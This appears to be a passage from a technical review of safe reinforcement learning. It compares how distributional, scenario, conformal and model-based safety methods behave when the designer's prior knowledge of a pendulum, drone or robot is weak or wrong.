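A disturbance can also depend on the input. Okawa and colleagues assume that the disturbance is uncorrelated with the exploration noise. If the two always moved together, for example because the motor shook its own mounting, the chance of breaking the limit in the same situation would be about 5%. The proof needs the stronger assumption that they are independent, because the sum of two uncorrelated normal variables may not be normal. For example, if the disturbance always had the same size as the effect of the noise but a random sign, the two would be uncorrelated,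 but their sum would be zero half the time and twice the effect of the noise the other half.

### The pendulum with a wrong mean or variance

The designer can choose the right kind of distribution and still get its parameters wrong. At a predicted speed of 5.0, as calculated earlier, subtracting the margin for gravity leaves 0.265 radians per second for the random push and the exploration noise. With the largest permitted noise, the random part of the next speed has a standard deviation of about 0.118. The table shows the chance that the next speed exceeds the limit.

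| True pushes | Worst-case gravity | No gravity error |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed: mean 0.5, deviation 0.1 | 1.3% | Practically zero |
| Deviation 0.2 | 10% | About one in a million |
| Mean 0.7 | 29% | Less than one in 100 billion |
| Mean 0.7 and deviation 0.2 | 38% | 0.007% |

The wrong mean does more harm here than the wrong deviation because it uses up most of the remaining distance at every step. Without the gravity error, the same mistakes do almost no harm because the 0.735 reserved for gravity can absorb them.

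The gravity error is zero when the rod hangs straight down or stands upright. When the rod is rising, gravity slows it and adds to the margin. At this predicted speed, either mistake on its own raises the chance of a violation above the permitted 1.3% only while the rod is falling and within about 43 degrees of horizontal, which is roughly a quarter of all angles. An engineer could run many tests with the wrong distribution, see few violations and conclude that the distribution is right.

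Improving the model can then make the plant less safe. If the designer adds gravity to the nominal model, the margin for gravity disappears and the agent may explore with the same noise at a predicted speed of 5.735. With a true mean of 0.7, the chance of breaking the limit at that speed is 29% at every angle. The design already assumed the wrong mean, but the margin for gravity had mostly masked the effect of that error.

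### Every distribution near the observed one

A designer who doubts the distribution can require safety under every distribution close to it. This is a distributionally robust constraint:

the smallest value of P_Q(safe), over all distributions Q within distance β of P̂, must be at least 1 − r

Here P̂ is the nominal distribution, usually based on data. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use a distance under which Q is within β of P̂ if one can turn P̂ into Q by shifting every possible outcome by at most β. Let H be the smallest safety margin during a planned run, and let L be its Lipschitz constant with respect to the disturbance. They prove that, for every such Q,

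P_Q(H < 0) ≤ P̂(H ≤ Lβ)

The controller therefore needs to simulate only the nominal distribution, but it counts a run as a failure unless its margin exceeds Lβ.

On the pendulum, β = 0.2 covers a mean of 0.7 instead of 0.5, because shifting every push by 0.2 turns one distribution into the other. The required margin rises from 0.22 to 0.42, and exploration stops at 4.84. No finite β covers the wrong standard deviation, because doubling the standard deviation of a normal distribution shifts a push that is ten standard deviations from the mean by another ten, and pushes can lie arbitrarily far from the mean. If each distribution is cut off at four standard deviations from its mean, β = 0.4 is enough.

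Cherenson and colleagues use this rule in a filter that follows a fast policy for as long as possible before switching to a backup policy. At each step, the filter considers M possible switching times and simulates N runs for each. If k of the runs fail, it computes the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would still have a chance of

ρ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)

where δ is the permitted chance that the samples mislead the filter. With N = 1,000, M = 50 and δ = 0.1, a switching time with no failures has a failure probability of at most 0.61%. The runs must be independent draws from P̂, but the pushes within a run may depend on the state and the input.

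The team tested the filter in simulation. A vehicle that could not stop had to avoid two obstacles, with a 10% chance of failure allowed. It was safe from 96% of 25 starting states, compared with 16% for an earlier version of the filter that ignored random disturbances. In a second test, a racing car had to complete half a lap. The fast policy alone succeeded in 92% of 50 trials with normally distributed noise, but in only 76% with noise taken from recorded prediction errors, which depended on the car's state and recent inputs. Adding the filter raised the success rate under recorded noise to 92%. An F-16 fighter jet in a canyon was safe in 88% of trials with the filter and 40% without it.

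The designer has to supply β, and Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating it as a tuning parameter if it is unknown. In the vehicle test, they knew β because they had created the nominal distribution by shifting samples of the true one by that amount. For the car, they chose β = 0.25, set L to 2.0 based on 100 earlier laps, and used a backup policy they had not formally verified. The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so the chance of error accumulates over a run.

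### Scenario sampling

In the scenario approach, the designer uses recorded disturbances directly, without estimating a distribution. The controller looks for the cheapest plan x that would have been safe for all N of them:

minimize c(x) subject to f(x, w(i)) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

where c is the cost and f is positive when the plan is unsafe. As *From Global to Local* (2026) explains, the guarantee has two levels. With confidence 1 − δ in the sample, the chance that a new disturbance makes the plan unsafe is at most r.

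The required sample size is easy to derive when the designer has to choose only one number, such as the pendulum's margin for random pushes. The designer uses the largest recorded push as the margin. This margin is too small only if all N records miss the largest 1.27% of possible pushes, which happens with probability (1 − r)^N. This is at most δ if

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − r)

For r = 1.27% and δ = 0.001, the designer needs 543 records. If the pushes are in fact normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is typically about 0.30, almost the same as the margin for a sub-Gaussian push. If the designer must choose d numbers and the problem is convex, (2/r)(ln(1/δ) + d) records are enough, or about 2,700 when d = 10.

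*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) gives a formula that also covers more general problems:

N ≥ (5/r)(ln(4/δ) + v ln(40/r))

where v measures the complexity of the candidate safety certificates. Even with v = 1, this requires about 6,500 records for the pendulum. The paper therefore switches to the scenario approach for certificates that are linear in their unknown coefficients.

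The records must be independent and come from the same distribution as future disturbances. Pushes recorded while the rod hangs at rest are of little use if pushes are stronger at high speed. Correlation over time is less of a problem if each record covers several steps. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes controllers in which each scenario is a sequence of disturbances over the whole planning horizon, so the pushes within a sequence may depend on each other as long as the sequences are independent.

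The sample size grows in proportion to 1/r, and reducing the permitted chance to 0.01% takes about 69,000 records, even with only one number to choose. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that the scenario guarantee cannot exclude rare but critical violations. Pfrommer and colleagues decided against sampling for their chance constraint because a small permitted risk would require too many samples.

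### Conformal prediction

Zhou and colleagues' filter, described earlier, bases its safety margin on the model's past errors. The basic form of this method, conformal prediction, starts with n recorded errors, called scores. On the pendulum, a score could be the amount by which a push exceeded its predicted value. The designer sorts the scores and uses the one at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − r)⌉

as the margin, where the brackets mean rounding up. The method assumes that the scores, including the next one, are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The next score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it exceeds the margin with probability at most r, whatever the shape of the distribution.

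For r = 1.27%, only 79 records are enough, compared with 543 for the scenario approach, because the guarantee is weaker. It limits only the average probability of exceeding the margin, taken over all the sets of records the designer might have collected. If the scores are independent and follow a continuous distribution, the true probability is above 1.27% for about 37% of those sets.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a moving plant. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) tests a conformal bound on a real seven-joint Franka Research 3 robot arm. The controller estimates the total disturbance from position measurements and cancels it, which works well if the disturbance changes slowly. It therefore needs a bound on the disturbance's rate of change rather than its size. Instead of assuming this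 bound, the controller uses the 90% quantile of the rates measured over a sliding window of recent steps.

The arm had to keep its hand on one side of a virtual wall. The hand crossed the wall when the barrier function had no disturbance compensation, and also when it used the disturbance estimate without an error bound. The version with the sliding-window bound kept the arm safe and was less conservative than versions with fixed bounds.

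Liu and colleagues conclude that the arm stays in the safe set with at least 90% probability if the scores in the window are exchangeable. This does not follow, because the formula allows the bound to fail with 10% probability at each step. The controller makes 1,000 decisions per second, so the bound could fail 100 times per second on average. A brief failure may do no harm, but the conformal guarantee does not rule out the arm leaving the safe set. Measurements taken a millisecond apart are also unlikely to be exchangeable.

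*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) addresses correlation and drift by giving recent scores more weight. A score i steps old has weight ρ^i, with ρ between 0 and 1. The unknown next score has weight 1 and is treated as infinite. The margin is the smallest value such that the scores at or below it carry at least a fraction 1 − r of the total weight. The infinite score always carries more than a fraction 1 − ρ, so the margin is infinite unless r is larger than 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.95, the method cannot guarantee 95% or more. Discounting old data faster therefore lowers the highest level the method can guarantee. Weighting also can't protect against a sudden change, because no earlier score contains any information about it.

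In their simulations, a robot had to follow a path around obstacles while an unknown force pulled it toward them, pushed it away or alternated between the two. They set the confidence level to only 60% because a higher level made the controller too cautious at first. The version that learned during the run never hit an obstacle in six settings with ten trials each, although its intervals contained the true force only 57% to 67% of the time. Other margins in the controller must have compensated for the remaining errors, as the gravity margin does on the pendulum. The team also flew a real 38-gram quadrotor in a figure eight in a 7.6-meter-per-second wind, and it kept a safe distance from two obstacles.

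Another variant, adaptive conformal inference, does not assume exchangeability. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses it to adjust when a filter switches to its safe policy. The standard rule raises the confidence level after every miss and lowers it slightly after every success. The share of misses then approaches r for any sequence of data, but only in the long run. If each miss changes the level by about 0.005, it takes around 100,000 steps to guarantee that the share is within 0.2 percentage points of r.

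When a learning agent updates its policy, the plant can enter new states, so scores collected under the old policy may not be exchangeable with those collected under the new one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adjusts the margin for this shift. In a simulation with several quadcopters, its prediction regions contained the true paths more than the required 90% of the time. The simulation does not show that the adjustment was necessary for safety, because all four rules in the comparison avoided collisions and the policy updates changed the data only slightly.

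## What weaker knowledge costs in performance

A designer who knows less about the plant has to accept a weaker guarantee or restrict the agent more. The table compares the principal methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) presents one of them, ATACOM, which uses a robot's equations to construct a set of actions that all respect the constraints. The agent can pick any of these actions, so it needs neither a backup policy nor an optimization at each step.

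| Method | What the designer supplies | What it guarantees | What it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Equations, input limits, range of the disturbance | No violation | More than a few state variables |
| Tube-based predictive control | Linear model, hard bound on everything it omits | No violation | Unbounded disturbances |
| ATACOM | Equations, differentiable constraints | No violation, or violations of bounded size if disturbances are bounded | Plants with unknown equations |
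| Barrier function with a learned drift (Cheng and colleagues) | Effect of the input, rough drift, valid barrier function | Safety with a stated probability | An unknown effect of the input |
| Nonlinear predictive safety filter | Model, error bound, terminal set with its controller | Safety with a stated probability | States too far from the terminal set |
| Okawa and colleagues | Linear model, error bound, normal disturbance | Safety with a stated probability at each step | Weak motors, limits on the rod's angle |
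| SafeOpt | Kernel, norm bound, one safe setting | All trials safe with high probability | Safe settings beyond an unsafe gap |
| LoSBO | Lipschitz constant, noise bound, one safe setting | All trials safe | Unbounded noise |
| Sampled plants (Vignola and colleagues) | Nominal model, kernel, norm bound, safe starting policy | Expected cost within budget, with high probability | Plants without a known safe policy |
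| SOOPER | Set of plausible models, fallback policy safe on all of them | Expected cost within budget, with high probability | Plants outside the set |
| Constrained policy optimization | Nothing about the plant | A loose limit on expected cost after each update, if the starting policy is safe | Safety from the first trial with an untested policy |

A designer who knows the full equations can't always use them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability at about four state variables. It adds that robust predictive control of fast systems often works only with linear models. On a larger plant, the designer may have to simplify a good model and accept the resulting error.

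### The pendulum with an exact model

If the designer adds gravity to the linear model of Okawa and colleagues, the agent no longer has to reserve 0.735 radians per second for it, and the condition for exploring becomes

6 − predicted speed ≥ 2.24 × 0.1

The agent may then explore up to a predicted speed of about 5.78 instead of 5.04. It may also add more noise to the torque:

| Predicted speed (radians per second) | Largest noise deviation, gravity left out (newton-meters) | Largest noise deviation, gravity modeled exactly (newton-meters) |
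|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 5.0 | 0.42 | 2.9 |
| 5.5 | no exploration | 1.3 |

At a predicted speed of 3.0, the exact model allows a third more noise than the rough model, but at 5.0 it allows seven times as much. The rough model is therefore most restrictive near the speed limit, where the pendulum's reward drives the agent.

The benefit also depends on the angle, because the exact model's predictions include gravity. Suppose the rod turns in the direction of the average push and the policy recommends no torque. With the rough model, the agent may explore up to a current speed of 4.54 at every angle, because the limit is set for the worst angle. With the exact model, the limit is still 4.54 when the rod falls through horizontal, but it is 5.28 when the rod hangs straight down or stands upright, and 6 when the rod rises through horizontal.

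The finished policy is also somewhat slower, because the agent must override any torque that fails the condition. Suppose a strong motor keeps the rod at the highest permitted predicted speed from hanging to upright. If we ignore the time the rod takes to reach that speed, the swing takes about 11 steps with the exact model and 14 with the rough one. The rod therefore spends three fewer steps upright in a run of 100, a small loss compared with the sevenfold difference in exploration noise.

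Weak knowledge can lower the final policy's reward, slow learning, or both. It can also change how much the controller computes at each step, although on the pendulum the exact model adds only one sine evaluation.

### Final reward

Krasowski and colleagues compared agents protected by a full model with agents that had no protection. Their main task was to hold a simulated drone near a fixed point while bounded disturbances pushed it around. They also used a simulated pendulum. For each plant, they computed a robust invariant set from the equations and enforced it in three ways:

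- Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one.
- Action projection swaps it for the closest safe one.
- Action masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions.

They trained five standard learning algorithms, ten times each, with every variant and without protection. All the protected agents stayed safe, while the unprotected ones still violated the constraints after converging. The protected agents also received more reward at the start of training and learned about as fast or faster. With a small penalty for each unsafe proposal, the agents using replacement or projection ended with a higher reward than the unprotected agents' average.

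Staying safe did not reduce reward in this test, but the tasks made that easy. A drone that hovers near its target also stays away from its limits. The pendulum only had to balance upright, and its motor could apply about three times the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal. In the running example, by contrast, the agent earns more by swinging the rod close to its speed limit.

The three variants used the same prior knowledge but earned different rewards. Without the penalty, replacement did better on average than projection or masking. Projection tends to move the plant to the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain at the next step. How a method corrects actions can therefore matter as much as what the designer knows, and a comparison that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

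*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a more informative comparison, testing several levels of knowledge on the same task. A particle on a line had to stay within a distance of 1 from the center, but its reward rose as it approached points at a distance of 2. Its acceleration was limited, so it had to brake in time. The table covers runs that started from states from which the particle could stay within the allowed distance.

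| Knowledge behind the controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model, optimal controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| Exact model, barrier function | −219.40 | 100% |
| Simplified model without the acceleration limit, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Simplified model without the acceleration limit, bold setting | −187.46 | 0% |
| No model, filter learned from experience | −220.64 | 100% |

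The simplified model reduced the return by about 10% at its cautious setting, while the learned filter reduced it by less than 1%. The simplified model left out how hard the particle can brake, the most important fact near the boundary. The learned filter had to learn this from data that included unsafe transitions, and Zhang and colleagues state that it has no formal guarantee. The comparison therefore does not mean that a designer is better off with no model than with a rough one.

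A similar pattern appeared with a simulated humanoid with 29 controlled joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. The walking policy alone was safe in 80.37% of runs. A filter with a simplified model raised this to 99.95% but kept at most 90% of the policy's return. The learned filter was equally safe and kept 97%. Some of this advantage may come from training, because only the learned filter was in place while the robot learned to walk. In the particle task, training the policy without its filter lowered the return from −220.64 to −230.45.

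Model error also reduces performance more when the plant has a small safety margin. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an agent chooses how long to wait between control updates, and longer waits are better. A shield predicts the next state with a nominal model and forces the shortest wait if the prediction looks unsafe. On a pendulum with a safety margin of 1.9 degrees, the average wait was 0.396 seconds when the model was correct. When the real rod had only 70% of the assumed mass, the shield intervened on about 30% of steps and the average wait fell to 0.246 seconds. A drone with a margin of 9 degrees kept its average wait within 2.5% of the original value under the same kind of error.

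Too much caution can also prevent a robot from finishing its task. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three filters that judge safety from the internal representation of a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see next. Two refused many safe actions and kept the planner from reaching most goals. With a filter that used a separately trained representation for safety, the robot reached more goals, but more runs ended with it touching a wall. These results come from one environment and one world model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

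### Learning speed

Older benchmarks made it hard to measure how much data a model saves because, as Brunke and colleagues observed, they lacked a common interface that gave controllers access to prior knowledge of the plant. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides simulated tasks with such an interface, including balancing a pole on a cart and flying a drone around a circle in a vertical plane.

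The experiments on both tasks compared a predictive controller that had a poor model with two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, that had no model. The controller's model had the right equations, but its parameters were overestimated by 150%. A Gaussian process learned the resulting errors from data.

Before any learning, the predictive controller performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. On the cart, it closely matched a standard controller that had the true parameters. PPO and SAC eventually performed about as well on the cart, and PPO also caught up on the drone. In these tasks, learning without a model required much more data but led to little or no loss in final performance.

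Constraint violations followed a similar pattern. The predictive controller and a learned barrier function needed far less data to reduce violations than PPO with a learned safety layer. After training, all three violated the constraints about equally rarely, while plain PPO remained worse. Comparing only the finished policies would miss most of the difference, because the violations happened during training. Such violations could break a physical plant many times in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

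Yuan and colleagues attribute the data savings largely to the reasonable prior model. But their test does not isolate the model's effect, because the predictive controller also plans ahead at every step, while PPO and SAC do not. They also did not try to find the best settings for each algorithm, so the factor of ten is only a rough guide.

A test in automated driving suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) combines a learning agent that adjusts the car's speed with a predictive controller that steers and brakes. The agent's training loss settled within 200,000 steps, while the loss of PPO alone was still high after 2.5 million. These losses are not directly comparable because the two agents choose between different kinds of actions, but the combined system also drove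 better.

### Computation

More knowledge often requires more computation because the controller has to use the model. The driving system took about 38 milliseconds per decision, more than 99% of it spent on the predictive controller. This was well within the 100 milliseconds available, but it would be too slow for a robot arm that makes 1,000 decisions per second.

Filters that don't plan ahead can be much faster. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports 0.20 milliseconds per safety check for its own filter and 0.64 milliseconds for a control barrier function, although recalculating the robot's intended path took another 5 milliseconds.

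A method without a model can also be slow if it searches for a safe action while the plant is running. Zhang and colleagues compared their filter, a neural network that outputs a corrected action directly, with a search through 1,025 random actions at each step. The search took 18 times as long. It did equally well on the particle, but on a simulated car it was safe in 96.88% of runs, compared with 100% for the network.

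Slow computation can reduce performance as well. Yuan and colleagues ran their predictive controller at a lower frequency to save computation time. They suspect this made it more sensitive to noise in its inputs, since each noisy action lasted longer. A designer with a good model may therefore do better with a simplified version that runs fast enough to correct errors sooner.

### When more data does not help

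The performance loss from a weak prior may be temporary, but only if the method uses its data to relax the constraints and the agent can collect the right data safely. The agent could then start cautiously, learn the plant and eventually act as freely as if the designer had known the plant all along. The cart experiment supports this possibility, because the predictive controller overcame a badly wrong model.

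The method of Okawa and colleagues never updates its error bound. After a million steps on the pendulum, it still uses a margin of 0.735 radians per second for gravity, even though gravity could be estimated quite precisely from the data. Subtracting the known effects of the torque and the average push from a recorded change in speed leaves gravity plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 400 such records at one angle would determine gravity there to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the designer used records from all angles to cut the error bound to 0.1, the agent could explore up to a predicted speed of 5.68, but the proof would then also have to account for the chance that the new bound is wrong.

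More data also can't help the agent use safe regions it has no safe way to reach, such as the dial positions beyond a resonance in the SafeOpt example. Trials on the near side hardly improve predictions for the far side, since even a perfect measurement removes only about 0.01% of the variance at a position three dial units away.

In the worst case, learning never starts. This happened with the weak-motor pendulum under hard bounds and in 30% of Fiedler and colleagues' SafeOpt runs with the correct norm bound. The agent then cannot collect the data that would show its caution to be unnecessary, so the designer must supply a better model, a tighter bound or a safe policy.

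Even with an exact model of the rod, the agent stays somewhat cautious, because it still reserves 0.22 radians per second for the random push.

### Missing comparisons

Okawa and colleagues compared their method only with their own earlier one. They did not run it with gravity in the model, so the limits of 5.78 radians per second and 2.9 newton-meters are calculated, and the experiments do not show how much faster the agent would learn. They also did not test it against the method of Cheng and colleagues, which would start with a wide margin for gravity and narrow it as the agent learned. The pendulum would suit that test well because gravity depends only on the state, as Cheng and colleagues assume.

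Other studies mostly compare full knowledge with none. Krasowski and colleagues gave all their protected agents the same full model. In the main result of *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter with an exact simulator made robot policies that act on images and written instructions safer in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. This is strong evidence that an exact model is valuable, but it does not show how much a model that is 10% wrong would help.

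*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, found that predictive control outperformed reinforcement learning in most studies with a known model, with a cost advantage below 4% in two studies and of 16% in another. Reinforcement learning did better in some studies with poor models, but the survey notes that those studies did not include robust control, which is designed for poor models.

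A direct test would keep the plant, the learning algorithm and the required probability of safety fixed, and vary only the prior knowledge. It would also count the violations in any data used to train a filter or a fallback policy, because otherwise a method that learned from thousands of simulated crashes would appear to need no prior knowledge. The running example would be an easy place to start. With half of gravity's effect in the model, the error bound falls from 0.735 to about 0.37 and exploration can continue to 5.41. Learning curves for the rough, half-corrected and exact models would show how much of the lost exploration matters for the reward.

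## What happens when the prior knowledge is wrong

A safety proof applies only to plants that satisfy its assumptions. Those assumptions can be wrong because a bound is too low or too high, because the equations leave something out, or because the plant changes after the designer has described it correctly.

### A bound set too low

Suppose the designer believes the pendulum's rod is 1 meter long, but it is actually 0.8 meters. With the shorter rod, gravity can change the speed by up to 0.92 radians per second in one step, instead of 0.735. The effect of torque is inversely proportional to the square of the length, so each newton-meter changes the speed by 0.234 instead of 0.15.

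At a predicted speed of 5.0 with no recommended torque, the method of Okawa and colleagues still permits torque noise with a standard deviation of 0.42 newton-meters. On the shorter rod, however, gravity can use up 0.92 of the remaining distance of 1, which leaves only 0.08 for randomness instead of 0.265. The noise also has a larger effect, and the random part of the next speed has a standard deviation of

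√((0.234 × 0.42)² + 0.1²) = 0.14

instead of 0.118. The distance to the limit is now only 0.58 standard deviations, and the chance of breaking the limit rises from 1.3% to about 28%. Gravity accounts for most of this. If the noise kept its original effect, the chance would still be 25%.

The agent gets no warning that the assumed length is wrong, because its safety check uses that length. The inequality still holds, so the agent keeps exploring. Tests may also miss the mistake, as they may with a wrong average push, because the risk is high only while the rod is falling near horizontal. SafeOpt also gives no warning when its confidence factor is too small.

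### A bound set too high

A designer who fears this mistake may choose a very cautious bound. Doubling the bound on gravity to 1.47 stops exploration at a predicted speed of 4.31 instead of 5.04. If the bound is above about 5.28, the agent cannot explore even from rest, because the average push alone brings the predicted speed to 0.5. If it is above about 5.78, no torque satisfies both speed limits, so the agent has no stay input either. The method allows this much caution only because it assumes a strong motor.

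Engineers can easily notice when a disturbance bound is too wide, because the agent barely moves, but the agent may never collect the data to correct it. Fisac and colleagues describe the same dilemma for bounds learned from data. In their method, the designer chooses the probability with which the bound should contain the true disturbance at each state. A probability close to 1 widens the bound everywhere and can leave the safe set empty, while a low probability gives a large safe set that the real drone may not be able to stay in.

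### Wrong equations and changing plants

Sometimes no change to a bound is enough. Suppose the pendulum's speed sensor reports each value one step late. The reading is 4.5, the motor has been off, and the policy recommends no torque, so the agent predicts a speed of 5.0. But the reading is already a step old, so the next speed includes two pushes and two steps of gravity. Near horizontal, it can average

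4.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.735 = 6.97

A delay of a twentieth of a second can push the rod's speed almost 1 radian per second past its limit. A larger error bound could cover this case, but not every case. If the motor was running, the prediction also leaves out the effect of the previous torque, which the method does not limit. A designer who knows about the delay can solve the problem by adding the previous torque to the state.

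A worn part can have a similar effect. If a gear has play between its teeth, a torque that reverses direction does nothing until the teeth meet again. The next speed then also depends on the position of the teeth, which the designer did not include in the state, so the same speed, angle and torque can lead to different next speeds. The agent may wrongly treat this variation as a random disturbance.

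A description can also start out correct and become wrong later. If a clamp slips during a run and shortens the rod from 1 meter to 0.8, the risk jumps to 28%, even though thousands of earlier steps matched the model. The earlier data now mislead the agent. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that recent measurements count for more than old ones.

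### Checking the model during flight

Fisac and colleagues let a drone learn to fly while a second calculation tests whether its safety analysis still deserves trust. The method works as follows:

1. A Gaussian process estimates the disturbance at each state from flight data and gives an interval that should contain it with 95% probability.
2. A reachability computation uses these intervals to find the safety value V and the safe policy.
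3. During flight, the drone compares its measured acceleration with the model's prediction and updates its estimate of the disturbance.
4. It calculates how probable it now is that the disturbance at the current state lies in the original interval.
5. If this probability falls below a threshold, or if V reaches zero, the safe policy takes over until both have recovered.

If new data move the estimate by one standard deviation and leave its spread unchanged, the probability in step 4 falls from 95% to 83%. A move of two standard deviations lowers it to 48%. Checking this probability is much faster than repeating the reachability computation, which took about two seconds in the experiments.

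Retreating with the safe policy can work even though the policy comes from the model in doubt. V defines a series of nested regions, and the policy keeps the drone inside a region as long as the true disturbance lies within its interval everywhere along that region's edge, even if the model is wrong elsewhere. Retreating early helps because it leaves more of these edges between the drone and the danger, and the model has to be right along only one of them.

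Ideally, the drone would calculate the probability that at least one such contour exists. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, so the experiments used the simpler check in step 4. That check guarantees only that, with at least the calculated probability, the safe policy does not lower V at the current state.

In one experiment, a quadrotor started with a cautious bound on the disturbance and replaced it with a learned one after ten seconds of flight. The learned bound was too low, which made the safe set too large. The check soon caught the error when the drone measured disturbances near the edges of their intervals, and the safe policy intervened several times to keep the drone away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, the drone computed a better bound and resumed its intended path.

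In another experiment, a lighter quadrotor flew up and down with a model-error bound of 2 meters per second squared, which easily covered its normal error. After about 45 seconds, the team changed the environment by switching on a fan on the floor, whose airflow had a stronger effect at lower heights. Without the online check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though its safe policy was active. With the check, it detected the discrepancy and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

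The setup gave the drone a good chance of detecting the problem in time, because the airflow grew stronger toward the floor and the drone could measure the change before it was in serious danger. A sudden gust just above the floor would have left it much less time.

### Keeping several models

A designer who doubts the form of the equations can write down several versions. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a set of candidate models. Each comes with a controller and a computer-checked proof that the controller is safe if the model is correct. At every step, the agent

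1. discards each model that cannot explain the last change of state,
2. finds the actions that are safe under all the remaining models, and
3. lets the learning algorithm choose one of them.

The safety proof assumes that the candidates include an accurate model. No observation contradicts that model, so the agent never discards it. The agent permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining models, so every permitted action is safe under the accurate one. The proof also assumes that at least one such action exists in every state.

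The candidate models may differ in structure as well as in their constants. An obstacle might stand still in one model, move in a straight line in another and swing back and forth in a third. Fulton and Platzer also provide tools that modify a model, for example by adding a disturbance, and adapt the controller and its proof to match.

On the pendulum, the candidates could be a 1-meter rod and a 0.8-meter rod. If each push changes the speed by at most 0.1, the agent can tell them apart in one step by applying 3 newton-meters while the rod hangs at rest. The speed then rises to between 0.35 and 0.55 on the longer rod and to between 0.60 and 0.80 on the shorter one. An active version of the algorithm favors such experiments because discarding a model can make more actions available.

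If the true length is 0.9 meters, the speed rises to between 0.46 and 0.66. If the pushes are spread evenly over their range, the agent keeps only the 1-meter model, which underestimates gravity, almost half the time. About a quarter of the time, the result fits neither model and the agent discards both. As written, the algorithm then permits every action, because no models remain to rule any out. The theorem assumes this case never happens, but a programmer should make the agent stop or fall back when it has no models left.

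Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control. An unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent had no crashes, compared with 204 under an earlier method that used a single model. They designed their experiments for cases where the candidate models include the true one, so this result does not show what happens when it is missing.

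A changing plant causes another problem because the algorithm does not normally bring back models it has discarded. In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian, and the algorithm restored the full set of models at the start of the second task. That works if the designer knows when conditions may change, but a clamp can slip without warning.

### Limiting the size of a violation

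Under input-to-state safety, an unexpected error may push the plant out of its safe set, but only by a limited distance. This limit shrinks to zero as the error does.

The barrier condition described earlier shows how this works. If an error that the model leaves out removes up to ε from the safety margin h at each step, the plant satisfies only a weaker version:

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x(k)) − ε

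Applying this inequality repeatedly from a safe starting state gives

h(x(k)) ≥ −ε/η

for every later step. The reason is that outside the safe set, the filter has to undo a fraction η of the violation at each step. Once the violation reaches ε/η, this recovery cancels the error.

Suppose the pendulum's filter already allows for bounded pushes and a gravity effect of 0.735, and the motor is strong enough to satisfy the condition. The shorter rod adds an error of 0.18 per step. With η = 0.2, the speed cannot exceed about 6.92 radians per second. With η = 0.5, the maximum is 6.37, but the rod may approach 6 faster in normal operation. If the bearings can withstand 9 radians per second, neither violation does any damage.

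The same formula holds for any ε, so the designer doesn't have to know it beforehand. But the formula treats ε as independent of the torque. The wrong length also makes each newton-meter 56% more effective than the model predicts, so ε grows with the torque the filter applies. The limits of 6.92 and 6.37 account only for the error in gravity.

Adaptive safety methods, such as the filter of Daş and colleagues, try to reduce the error during operation by narrowing the range of each unknown constant. The violation can shrink as the estimate improves, but only if the initial range contains the true value.

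If the assumed range doesn't contain the true value, data can make the agent more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the designer assumes the largest effect of gravity is between 0.68 and 0.78, when it is actually 0.92. With the motor off, the agent measures a change of 0.86 as the rod falls through horizontal. Since the push is at most 0.1, the effect of gravity must be at least 0.76. Combined with the initial range, this leaves 0.76 to 0.78, so the agent appears to know gravity almost exactly. A later measurement above 0.88 would leave no possible value and expose the mistake. An engineer should therefore be suspicious when a range shrinks quickly toward one of its ends.

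### Correcting safety values online

Some recent methods update the safety analysis while the plant is running. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) starts from an approximate safety value function and improves it with repeated reachability updates. When conditions change, the method continues from the current values instead of starting again, which takes far fewer steps if the change is local.

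RefineCBF updates every point on a grid of states and can enlarge or shrink the safe set. HJ-Patch, another version of the same method, updates only points near the edge of the safe set. This makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor, but it can only shrink the set. If the motors weaken or the disturbance grows, HJ-Patch checks the whole edge again.

In hardware tests of RefineCBF, a real quadcopter had to fly through a narrow passage with a fan in it. With online updates, the drone got through in 9 of 10 trials. When the controller assumed still air, the wind pushed the drone into the wall every time. In another test, a second obstacle came into view only after the drone had passed the first. The drone avoided it in all 10 trials with updates and hit it in all 10 without them. The safety values settled again in less than two seconds.

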